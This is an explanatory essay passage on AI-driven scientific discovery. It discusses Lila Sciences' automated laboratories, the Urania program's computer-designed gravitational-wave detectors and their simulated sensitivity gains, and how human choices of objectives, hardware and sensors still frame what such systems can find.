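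Lila Sciences, another American company, covers more fields, from DNA to catalysts. Its *Building Scientific Superintelligence to solve humankind's greatest challenges* cites Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and says that people should build systems that learn for themselves "instead of hard-coding expert knowledge into tools". The company's automated laboratories, which it calls AI Science Factories, are supposed to do for science what proof checkers do for mathematics. Its *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* says that real experiments provide "the reward signal the model needs to learn". Lila Sciences says it has already run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments.

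Lila's model also uses molecular simulators, protein-structure predictors and programs that solve the equations of quantum chemistry, so expert knowledge still reaches it through these tools, even if engineers don't write that knowledge into the model itself. Customers will set some of the goals. Newsroom America reports that Amazon committed up to $100 million in December 2026 to a programme that will use Lila's AI and laboratories to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials.

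Both plans could produce plenty of evidence for the weak claim that AI can find facts nobody has written down. A better superconductor, for example, would be a major discovery even if existing concepts described it completely.

### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by a program

In the robot laboratories, people had mostly decided which instruments to use. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had a program design the instrument. LIGO's detectors are based on Michelson's layout, with arms four kilometres long. Physicists have improved this layout over decades by adding mirrors and other parts.

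Far more layouts are possible than people could try. One laser, four mirrors or beam splitters and two light detectors can form about 3,000 layouts. With ten mirrors or beam splitters, there are more than 100 million, each with at least 20 settings to adjust. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

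Searching separately through each layout would take too long, so Krenn and colleagues represented the layout itself as a set of adjustable numbers. They started with a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Gradually raising a mirror's transparency until it lets all the light through has the same effect as removing it. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers. A program called Urania began with thousands of different settings, used a simulator to calculate the sensitivity of each, and repeatedly adjusted the numbers to improve it. It also removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

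Urania found 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector. The team tuned Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies before comparing them, so the designs' advantage came from their layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over the tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use, including black-hole mergers | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
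| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

In the last of these ranges, the average gain in sensitivity was a factor of 4.1. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can register the same event from 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space and could detect up to about 69 times as many such events.

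These gains come from simulations that leave out some real problems. The main comparison included quantum noise and laser noise. When the team calculated the noise from heat in the mirror coatings, it was unacceptably high in simplified designs with very short cavities, so they optimised those designs again with longer cavities. A related method has experimental support, however. Krenn's group had earlier used software to find a new way to entangle particles that have never interacted, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that a Chinese team then built the experiment and it worked.

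### What physicists could explain

Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs "looked like alien things" and had no sense of symmetry or beauty. The team took months to understand one of them. The program had added a three-kilometre ring to circulate the light before it reached the detector. The ring probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment.

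Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. The one for supernovae uses the pressure of light on mirrors weighing only ten grams, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. They describe this as a new generalisation of a known effect, the optical spring. Making a design easy to understand can also make it worse, as with the neutron-star design, whose simplified version is half as sensitive as the original.

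Other designs remained unexplained. Fischer (2025), in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, says that the researchers recognised many known techniques but many of the program's tricks were "completely alien" to them. Such a trick might be an engineering concept that people lack, which would support the strong claim. It can't be new fundamental physics, because the simulator contains only the physics that people put in. The designs are like AlphaZero's strategies, which were new to chess players but followed from the rules of chess.

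People had also chosen the lasers, mirrors and other parts, and set limits such as a maximum path of four kilometres. They also chose the objective. Adhikari hopes to discover "the wild new astrophysical thing no one has imagined", but the team picked the frequencies by thinking about sources that physicists already expect. A detector still responds to any strong enough wave in its range, whatever produced it, but it could miss an unimagined source at other frequencies.

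### Which choices the machine takes over

Letting a machine choose experiments within a given space can remove human habit from the selection. A program has no preference for popular amines or symmetrical layouts unless its training or objective introduces one. But Klimesch, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, describes AI-based design as having "biases distinct from those of human experts". A program's biases may be easier to correct. If it picks experiments partly at random, it can log the probability of each choice, which chemists can't do for their own habits. Later users can then reweight the results, though reweighting can't make up for experiments the space left out.

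Much of the remaining human framing moves to the objective, which the machine may satisfy in ways that nobody wanted. Krenn and colleagues had to check sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range because, with fewer, Urania produced useless designs that were sensitive only at the frequencies being checked. Even a well-chosen objective doesn't reward unexpected findings unrelated to it. A search for superconductors that rewards low electrical resistance will score a sample with strange magnetic behaviour as a failure, and people will notice the magnetism only if the laboratory measured it and kept the reading.

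In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over large-scale exploration while people remain central to framing the problems. People would then still choose the objectives.

The hardware also reflects human framing. Bai and colleagues' system can build new controls and robot skills and rearrange a laboratory, but it still works with instruments people have built. The Institute for Progress says automation is best for varying known conditions over a range, and that open-ended exploration still needs people. It also notes that many important discoveries came from new measurement techniques, such as the discovery of cells with the microscope. People could not have found cells by choosing more carefully what to look at with the naked eye.

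A system that could redesign its sensors would go further, because a sensor limits what any model can learn from its readings. Suppose a crystal grows in 90% of attempts on dry days and 10% on humid days, half of all days are humid, and the laboratory doesn't record humidity. No model can then predict the result correctly more than half the time. If the system tries various materials as sensors and finds one whose electrical resistance changes with humidity, its predictions can be right 90% of the time, and the uncertainty about each attempt falls from 1 bit to about 0.47. The system needs only a reward for better predictions, not a concept of humidity, so the same process could in principle lead it to a quantity that people have never named.

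A machine that chose its own measurements would find only quantities that affect something it already measures and tries to predict. It would also have to find them by physical trial and error, since a simulator can't show how a sensor would respond to something missing from its equations. Silver and Sutton point out that learning from physical experience can go no faster than the experiments. Urania could compare thousands of detectors without building any because physicists already had a theory of gravitational waves and knew how a detector would respond to them.
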